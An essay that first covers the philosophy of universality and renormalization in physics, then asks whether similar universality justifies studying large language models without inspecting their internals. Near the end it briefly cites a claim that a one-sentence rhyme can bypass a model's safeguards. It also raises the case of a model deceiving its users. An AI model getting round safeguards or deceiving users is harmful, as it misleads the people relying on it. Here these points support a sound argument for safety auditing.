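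Povich's own proposal gives renormalization a narrower role. On this view, an explanation describes what a result depends on, which lets us work out what would have happened if things had been different. Renormalization is a way of discovering which features an exponent depends on, and those features explain the exponent. Batterman would say that the discovery is a large part of the explanation. Either way, nobody could have listed these features with any confidence before doing the calculation.

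### Causes

In 2000 Batterman argued that renormalization explanations are not causal, because they omit the causal details of individual systems. Sullivan (2019), in *Universality Caused*, replies that ordinary causal explanations also omit such details. For example, we can say that a jar burst because the gas inside it got hot and its pressure rose, without tracking individual molecules.

Reutlinger gives a different argument, that the central step of the explanation isn't causal. Causes come before their effects, but coarse-graining turns one formula for a system's energy into another, and the first formula doesn't occur before the second. Sullivan answers that no process of abstraction is something that happens in the system. On Sullivan's view, whether the explanation is causal depends on whether the simplified formula still describes the system's physical interactions, as each coarse-grained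 formula does.

Sullivan contrasts this with a purely mathematical explanation. A father can't divide 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any, and this would be true under any laws of physics. An exponent, however, depends on physics, because a different kind of interaction can put the magnet in a different class. Sullivan uses golden moles and marsupial moles to show that an explanation can cover several systems at once and still be causal. The two aren't closely related, but they look alike because both evolved in similar habitats.

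Sullivan claims only that the noncausal reading is unproven. The moles are an imperfect parallel, since a habitat acts on a population over time and it is less clear that three-dimensionality acts on a crystal. But an experimenter can grow a magnetic film a few atoms thick instead of a solid block and measure a different exponent. Changing the dimension therefore changes the result, which on some accounts of causation is enough to make dimension a cause.

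### Infinite systems and finite magnets

A critical fixed point has an infinite correlation length, but every real magnet is finite. The philosopher Margaret Morrison and others conclude from this that explaining universality relies on something that no theory of finitely many atoms can supply. Batterman limits his version of the argument to explanation and accepts that atomic theory correctly describes what fluids and gases are made of.

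Saatsi and Reutlinger grant that physicists need the fixed point but deny that it represents anything in the magnet. They ask which changes to a magnet would, according to the explanation, put it in a different universality class. A different dimension, a different symmetry, or a sufficiently different range of interaction would do so. The fixed point isn't on this list because it isn't a property of the magnet that could have been different. It helps physicists find what the exponent depends on, much as a map's grid lines help travelers find a town.

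The sizes involved make this plausible. In a uniaxial magnet 1 centimeter wide, with atoms 0.3 nanometers apart and held at its critical temperature, a block of spins can double in width about 25 times before it fills the crystal. By then the most persistent irrelevant detail has shrunk to about one two-millionth of its original size, so treating the crystal as infinite introduces only a tiny error.

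Someone could still object that the atoms alone don't explain why the space of possible interactions has fixed points. Saatsi and Reutlinger leave this open, though they doubt that the problem is special to renormalization. For example, no walker could cross all seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once because of how the bridges connected the parts of the city. The physics of stone and timber doesn't use the concept of connectedness, but this doesn't mean that the bridges contained anything besides matter.

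### Tracing the explanation down to molecules

Franklin (2019), in *Universality Reduced*, tries to fill part of this gap. The renormalization argument assumes that a system near its critical point looks much the same at every scale, and Franklin derives this from the behavior of molecules. As a fluid approaches its critical point, the latent heat, the energy needed to turn liquid into vapor, falls to zero, and the fluid becomes extremely easy to compress. Bubbles can then grow with almost no added energy, so they form at all sizes. In some fluids, they scatter enough light to turn a clear liquid milky. Patches of reversed spins play the same role in a magnet.

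Ordinary boiling doesn't have this effect, because forming each bubble still requires latent heat. Near the critical point, large fluctuations dominate and the details of individual molecules stop mattering. Franklin aims to show that every part of the renormalization explanation can be understood in terms of microscopic physics, not to replace that explanation, which is simpler and applies more widely than any account of particular molecules.

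Franklin describes the argument as heuristic. Similarity across scales explains the power laws but not their exponents. At their critical points, a thin film and a solid crystal each look the same at every scale, yet their exponents differ. Franklin accepts that only the renormalization group can currently predict how far universality extends.

A related dispute concerns where the calculation should begin. Franklin (2018) argues that the block-spin method, which begins with individual spins, doesn't adequately explain universality and that only a second version, based on field theory, does. It starts from a formula for the energy of the order parameter, adds terms for the details of a material, and shows that these terms fade. Batterman objects that the basic formula already has the symmetry of the class built in and ignores much of what distinguishes one substance from another. He says that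 using it for both a fluid and a magnet first requires a justification, which has to start from the atoms.

Morita (2026), in *Universality as Presupposed and Recovered Simplicity*, distinguishes simplicity that is presupposed from simplicity that is recovered. Like critical behavior, the ideal gas law is universal, since helium and nitrogen both obey it closely when dilute. But its simplicity is presupposed, because physicists derive it by assuming that molecules have no size and don't attract each other. The differences between gases never enter the calculation, so it can't show that they are unimportant. The simplicity of critical behavior is recovered, because a renormalization calculation includes such differences and then shows that they fade.

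The two can lead to different answers. Morita mentions the van der Waals equation, which adds the size and attraction of molecules to the gas law in a simplified way. It predicts a critical point and the same exponent for all fluids, but the exponent is the mean-field value of 1/2. Nothing in the equation shows that the fluctuations it leaves out matter.

### One magnet, two questions

These philosophers agree on most of the physics, including what renormalization shows about which properties determine an exponent. They disagree about whether the calculation or the shared features explain universality, whether the explanation is causal, and whether it reduces to facts about atoms, but settling these questions would not change the predicted exponents.

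Whether an explanation can omit microscopic detail depends more on which fact about a magnet needs explaining. Suppose a uniaxial magnet behaves like an Ising model in which only nearest neighbors interact. Let J be the strength of that interaction and k Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The table gives the results for three crystal structures.

| Arrangement of atoms | Nearest neighbors | Critical temperature, in units of J/k | β |
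|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cubic | 6 | 4.51 | 0.3265 |
| Body-centered cubic | 8 | 6.35 | 0.3265 |
| Face-centered cubic | 12 | 9.80 | 0.3265 |

A physicist can ignore the differences between the rows when explaining why β is 0.3265, but needs both the row and the value of J to explain the critical temperature, because doubling J doubles that temperature. J depends on how the electrons of neighboring atoms interact, which varies from one compound to another. Iron loses its magnetism at 1,043 K and nickel at about 630 K, and no universality class accounts for the difference. Franklin notes that in fluids, too, the energies binding molecules together, which help determine the critical point, depend on the material.

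Weak interactions also affect the critical temperature. In a simple cubic crystal, each atom has 12 next-nearest neighbors. If their interaction is a tenth as strong as that between nearest neighbors, a mean-field estimate puts the critical temperature 20 percent higher than with nearest-neighbor interactions alone, but the exponent stays the same.

Renormalization can also be used to calculate a critical temperature, but only if the strengths of the microscopic interactions are known. The interactions and the temperature determine where the renormalization flow starts, and the critical temperature is the one at which the flow leads to the critical fixed point. Because the flow erases almost all information about where it started, the critical temperature can't be inferred from the critical exponent.

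Even predicting the exponent requires some knowledge of the microstructure. Saatsi and Reutlinger give the example of an interaction that weakens with distance r as 1/r^ω. In three dimensions, a uniaxial magnet has the usual Ising exponents if ω is above about 5, but mean-field exponents if ω is between 3 and 4.5. In the mean-field case, a physicist who assumed that the interaction's range didn't matter would predict an exponent of 0.3265 when the true value is 1/2.

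The stability that Batterman describes also has limits of this kind. Suppose next-nearest neighbors in the simple cubic crystal tend to point in opposite directions, which makes λ negative. As long as λ stays above −1/4, the spins still line up at low temperature and the magnet remains in the Ising class. Below −1/4, they form layers that alternate between up and down. The order parameter then needs three components, one for each direction in which the layers can stack, and the Ising exponent no longer applies. To predict the exponent, a physicist needs to know whether λ is above or below −1/4, but not its exact value.

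## Whether universality justifies studying large models without their internals

To predict a magnet's critical exponent, a physicist needs a few facts about its atoms and can leave out the rest. If large neural networks formed a universality class, researchers might also learn what they want to know about a model without examining its weights, features or circuits. That conclusion depends on four premises:

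1. Large networks share the behavior in question.
2. They share it because the differences between them fade at large scale, and not by coincidence or because they trained on the same data.
3. The networks people want to understand are in the regime where those differences have faded.
4. The quantity people want to know is one of the shared ones.

All four hold for the exponent β of a uniaxial magnet very near its critical temperature. The argument fails for an ionic fluid measured too far from its critical point, and for a magnet's critical temperature, which systems in the same universality class do not share.

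### Whether large networks behave alike

Some of the best evidence that models with different architectures behave alike comes from Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They trained a transformer, a Mamba model and a modern recurrent network called RWKV on the same text in the same order, each from six random starts. From step 80 of 4,000 onward, the models' log-probabilities for test words had a correlation of at least 0.93, even between architectures.

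Michaelov and colleagues also tested existing transformers with up to 12 billion weights. All the models went through similar stages. Their predictions first resembled the overall frequencies of words, then of two-word sequences, then of longer ones. Three simple quantities explained up to 98 percent of the variation in the log-probabilities: how common a word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to the context.

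This agreement is impressive, but a correlation of 0.93 means that one model's log-probabilities account for only about 86 percent of the variation in another's. Each of the three architectures was also trained on only about 2 billion tokens. The test was weighted toward ordinary words because it left out any sentence with a capitalized word after the first, which excludes most names. Even copies of a single model disagree most on rare tokens, so the evidence for shared behavior is strongest for average predictions on everyday text.

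### Why they behave alike

In a 2023 blog post, *The "it" in AI models is the dataset*, jbetker, then at OpenAI, concluded from training many generative models that nearly all models with enough weights and training time converge to the same point if they learn from the same data. Architecture, optimizer and training settings would then affect only how efficiently a model reaches that point. *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025) similarly attributes the general shape of scaling laws mainly to the data, but it attributes their coefficients to both the data and the model.

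On this view, architecture is an irrelevant detail but training data are not. Researchers could ignore a model's internals but would need to know its training data. They could also expect different companies' models to agree less if the companies stopped training on similar text.

Neither post measures how fast the differences between architectures fade. Lourie and colleagues come closer, though for training settings instead of architectures. They trained small language models with randomly chosen settings. At 4 million weights, 7.9 percent of the choices came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, and at 134 million weights, 28.1 percent did. Near the optimum, the number of settings that independently affected the loss fell to about one. Some of the improvement may come from using a fixed threshold, since larger models generally have lower losses, but the trend is what we would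 expect if the settings were irrelevant details.

Other architectural details matter more as compute increases. The boundary operator's advantage over a standard transformer, for example, grew with compute. Because architectural details don't always matter less at scale, researchers have to check each one.

That check can require looking inside a network. Some of the evidence for Liu and Gore's proposed mechanisms comes from measurements of output weights and individual layers. If their theory is right, researchers can rely on those measurements instead of repeating them for every new model.

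### Whether practical networks are in the right regime

The largest networks may be the simplest to describe. Simon and colleagues use the name "Discretization Hypothesis" for the common belief among theorists that a finite network is a noisy approximation to an infinitely large one, much as a weather simulation on a grid approximates continuous air. Enlarging the network would be like using a finer grid, so the biggest models would be closest to the limit that theorists can analyze. Simon and colleagues say that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise or proved it, and they would consider it false if finite size turned out to give networks some general benefit that nothing else could provide.

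Even if the hypothesis is true, researchers can't use it to determine how close a given model is to the limit. Liu and Gore leave open which regime matters most for language and what determines it. Most of the evidence is also about pretraining, but the models people use have usually been fine-tuned too. Fine-tuning can amplify differences, as it did in the three runs that reasoned in Greek.

### Forecasting loss

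Researchers can forecast the loss of a large model accurately without knowing its features or circuits. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models of particle-physics data, using training runs of up to 3 × 10^18 operations. It then predicted the losses of five later models outside that range, with an average error of 0.26 percent and a largest error of 0.66 percent. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) used 221 Chinchilla runs with up to 4 billion weights to predict the losses of 23 larger models. The average error was 1.34 percent with a power law and 0.79 percent with a quadratic surface fitted to the logarithms.

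These forecasts don't depend on universality. In each case the small and large models belong to one family, so the method needs only a smooth trend within that family. The trend doesn't have to be a power law, and the more accurate of the two Chinchilla formulas isn't one. Universality would help with an architecture that nobody has trained at many sizes, because if the exponents were already known, a few runs would be enough to estimate the coefficients.

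An error in the exponent matters more the further a forecast reaches. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that the resulting uncertainty grows with the logarithm of the distance:

relative error in reducible loss ≈ error in exponent × ln(target compute / largest compute in the fit)

If the exponent is off by 0.005, the error is about 2.3 percent at 100 times the compute and 4.6 percent at 10,000 times. Forecasts of abilities have a shorter range. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), predictions of a benchmark's success rate were reliable only up to about 100 times the compute of the largest model in the fit.

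### Transferring settings from small models to large ones

Training a large model many times to find its best learning rate would be too expensive. Maximal update parameterization, or μP, lets researchers tune the learning rate on a narrow network and calculate the right value for a wide one. Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived the method by working out how the settings must change with width so that a very wide network still learns features.

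The learning rate has to change because two kinds of sum behave differently. Before training, a hidden neuron's weights are random, so its n weighted inputs partly cancel. With the usual starting weights, their total is about the same size at any width n.

A training step doesn't change the weights randomly. The usual optimizers for language models change each weight by roughly the learning rate η, in whichever direction lowers the loss. For a given example, these changes line up with the inputs and push the neuron's total the same way:

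change in total ≈ η × n × typical size of an input

The sum of n random contributions grows as √n, but the sum of n coordinated ones grows as n. If the learning rate η stays fixed, a step that works well in a narrow network will be far too large in a wide one.

μP keeps the change in the total about the same at every width, a criterion that *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) extends to networks with several parallel paths. For hidden layers, this means dividing the learning rate by the width, as *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) explains. If researchers tune a network of width 256, a network of width 4,096 should use one-sixteenth of the hidden-layer learning rate. The embedding layer, which looks up a list of numbers for each token, doesn't add up n inputs, so its learning rate stays the same.

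*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) shows that in deep linear networks, the best base learning rate under μP approaches a nonzero constant as width grows, whereas without μP it drifts toward zero. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) points out that for the method to be useful, the best learning rate must also converge quickly compared with the model's performance. Otherwise, the performance lost by using a slightly wrong learning rate could cancel much of the gain from a wider network.

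Theory doesn't yet fully explain why μP works so well. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) finds that settings transfer well even though the assumptions behind μP don't hold. The paper tested 16 combinations of μP's rules and traced most of the benefit to the embedding layer. When standard training used a much larger learning rate for that layer alone, settings transferred about as well as with μP. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports that transfer works mainly in the early stages of training unless researchers also adjust the weight decay.

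An aggregate trend can also break without warning. In one experiment in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025), the best learning rate steadily approached 0.1 as width increased, then jumped at a width of 8,192. The curve of loss against learning rate had two low points, perhaps because different learning mechanisms dominated at different widths. Fixing the problem meant treating the layers separately. Dividing the second layer's learning rate by 50 left roughly one low point and lowered the loss.

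μP is probably the most useful case of ignoring microscopic detail, because researchers don't need to know what any neuron in the trained network does. But the detail that fades here is width, not architecture. The derivation starts from the equations of a particular architecture, and researchers have to extend it for others, such as hybrids of transformers and state-space models.

### Small and simple models as stand-ins

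Lourie and colleagues recommend using small models to choose between designs, if researchers tune them thoroughly. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million weights and tested the laws at 268 million. The fitted law was accurate when they tried 256 combinations of settings per size, but no scaling law was visible when they tried only four. They then used small models to study where a transformer should normalize its signals, a question that had taken the field years to settle. Normalizing before each block worked better than normalizing after it as the models grew.

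A stand-in can also be much simpler than the real network. Simon and colleagues discuss deep linear networks, whose training can often be solved exactly. These networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first, and practical networks likewise tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. Another simplification makes the network's output linear in its weights. The resulting model predicts some behavior well but often greatly overestimates how much data a network needs, because it can't learn new features. A simplified model is therefore reliable only for questions that don't depend on what it leaves out.

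### Coefficients and the behavior of one model

Even if every language model shared the same exponents, engineers would still need the coefficients. In Liu and Gore's theory, the best number of training tokens per weight is

D/N = (c_D/c_N)³

where c_D and c_N are the coefficients for data and model size. If a new architecture lowers c_N by 20 percent and leaves c_D unchanged, the best ratio of tokens to weights nearly doubles. Other decisions are less sensitive. For the Chinchilla models, Liu and Gore calculate that width should be about 64 times depth, but the loss hardly changes for ratios between 20 and 180. They argue that improving models in the near term depends on understanding the coefficients, which may vary with both the data and the architecture.

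Measuring a quantity that isn't universal doesn't necessarily require looking inside the model. Physicists can measure a magnet's critical temperature with a thermometer, and engineers can estimate coefficients from loss curves. People can also test a model's behavior directly, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, describes such behavioral evaluations as a practical way to audit models at scale.

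Direct tests are much less informative about rare failures. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95 percent confidence. At a million requests a day, that would allow 300 failures a day. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is unlikely when someone is trying to make the model fail. Universality can't provide the missing information, because networks with the same loss can behave differently on rare or adversarial inputs.

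A comment on the LessWrong post *interpretability through two lenses biology and physics* makes a similar objection to large-scale descriptions. The commenter argues that if a one-sentence rhyme can bypass a model's safeguards, a single quantity averaged over millions of parameters will miss the event that matters.

Physics has a name for one version of this problem. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* warns of "dangerously irrelevant" features, which shrink under coarse-graining but still affect large-scale behavior. A magnet in more than four dimensions is a standard example. Near the critical temperature, its free energy is, up to constants,

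F = tM² + uM⁴

Below the critical temperature, t is negative, and the magnetization that minimizes F satisfies M² = |t|/(2u). The coefficient u shrinks with each round of renormalization, so it counts as irrelevant, but setting it to zero makes the predicted magnetization infinite. Similarly, a feature in a network might contribute almost nothing to the average loss and still determine how the model responds to a rare request.

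### When the internals agree as well

Universality in physics makes microstructure less worth studying, because materials with very different atoms share the same exponents. But if neural networks also converge on similar internal representations, their internals could be more worth studying, because a discovery about one network's features or circuits may apply to many others. Simon and colleagues say that a precise account of this similarity would give researchers confidence that a theory developed for one model applies to others.

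This would matter because studying internals is slow. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a DeepMind study that took months of intensive work on a single task in the 70-billion-weight Chinchilla model. That effort would be much easier to justify if the results also applied to later models. But the neurons the study identified performed worse when the task's format changed slightly, so the finding didn't fully carry over even within the same network.

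The evidence suggests that some kinds of findings will transfer between networks better than others. Transformers and Mamba use a similar general method for induction, and many of their common features match, but few individual neurons recur even between separately trained copies of one model. An algorithm found in one network is therefore a good hypothesis to test in another, but a list of important neurons probably isn't.

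Convergence could also make some internal studies unnecessary. Karkada and colleagues predicted the circle of months from word statistics, so researchers may sometimes be able to infer a representation from the data. But shared behavior and shared internals don't reveal a fault that only one model has, so someone still has to test or examine that model to find it.

### Positions on aggregate study

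People who recommend studying networks from the top down mostly justify it by the networks' complexity rather than by universality. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents behavioral research as a way to study networks whose workings are too complicated to trace. Complexity is a weaker reason than universality for ignoring internals, because a mechanism can be hard to trace and still determine what a model does.

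AI Frontiers also argues from complexity. It compares AI models to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following every molecule, and says detailed inspection is often unnecessary or even misleading. But it recommends representation engineering, which still measures and changes patterns of activity inside the network. The article also argues against mechanistic interpretability on the grounds that a compressed explanation leaves out the edge cases where risks often arise, but an average loss or a benchmark score leaves them out too.

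Other researchers want large-scale laws without abandoning the study of models' internals. *interpretability through two lenses biology and physics* cites convergence across architectures as a reason to look for general principles, but predicts that studying circuits will remain useful. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2023) proposes first cataloging what models do, then using the catalog to guide explanations of how they do it. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) argues that even a complete microscopic account wouldn't by itself reveal the large-scale organization that explains a model's behavior.

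Song, Cao and colleagues come closer to a purely aggregate science in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (2025). They propose a large-scale description of how language models generate outputs within agents, and say it doesn't depend on the details of the model. In Morita's terms, such simplicity is only presupposed until someone shows that the effects of the omitted details fade.

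Simon and colleagues want a mechanics of learning that predicts aggregate quantities such as loss, and they take universal behavior as a sign that such a theory is possible. They don't expect the theory to replace interpretability. They compare the mechanics of learning to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology, and think all three will probably be necessary. A theory of learning could explain when features correspond to directions, but it couldn't identify what a feature means. Interpretability research also finds phenomena for the theory to explain, such as the algorithm networks learn for modular addition. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), Ku, Campbell and colleagues also favor studying models at several levels, using methods from cognitive science.

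*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* proposes using renormalization to guide the study of internals. Researchers would group a network's features by scale, choose a behavior to track, and look for a guarantee that changes to the discarded features can't alter that behavior by more than a set amount. The proposal needs only a separation of scales, meaning that fine details have a limited effect on the chosen behavior, and not the fixed points that a universality class requires. Such a separation could exist in one network even if no other network behaved the same way.

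The guarantee would apply only to the behavior that researchers chose to analyze. A feature could be irrelevant to the average loss but relevant to whether the model deceives its users, so researchers would need a separate analysis for each behavior.
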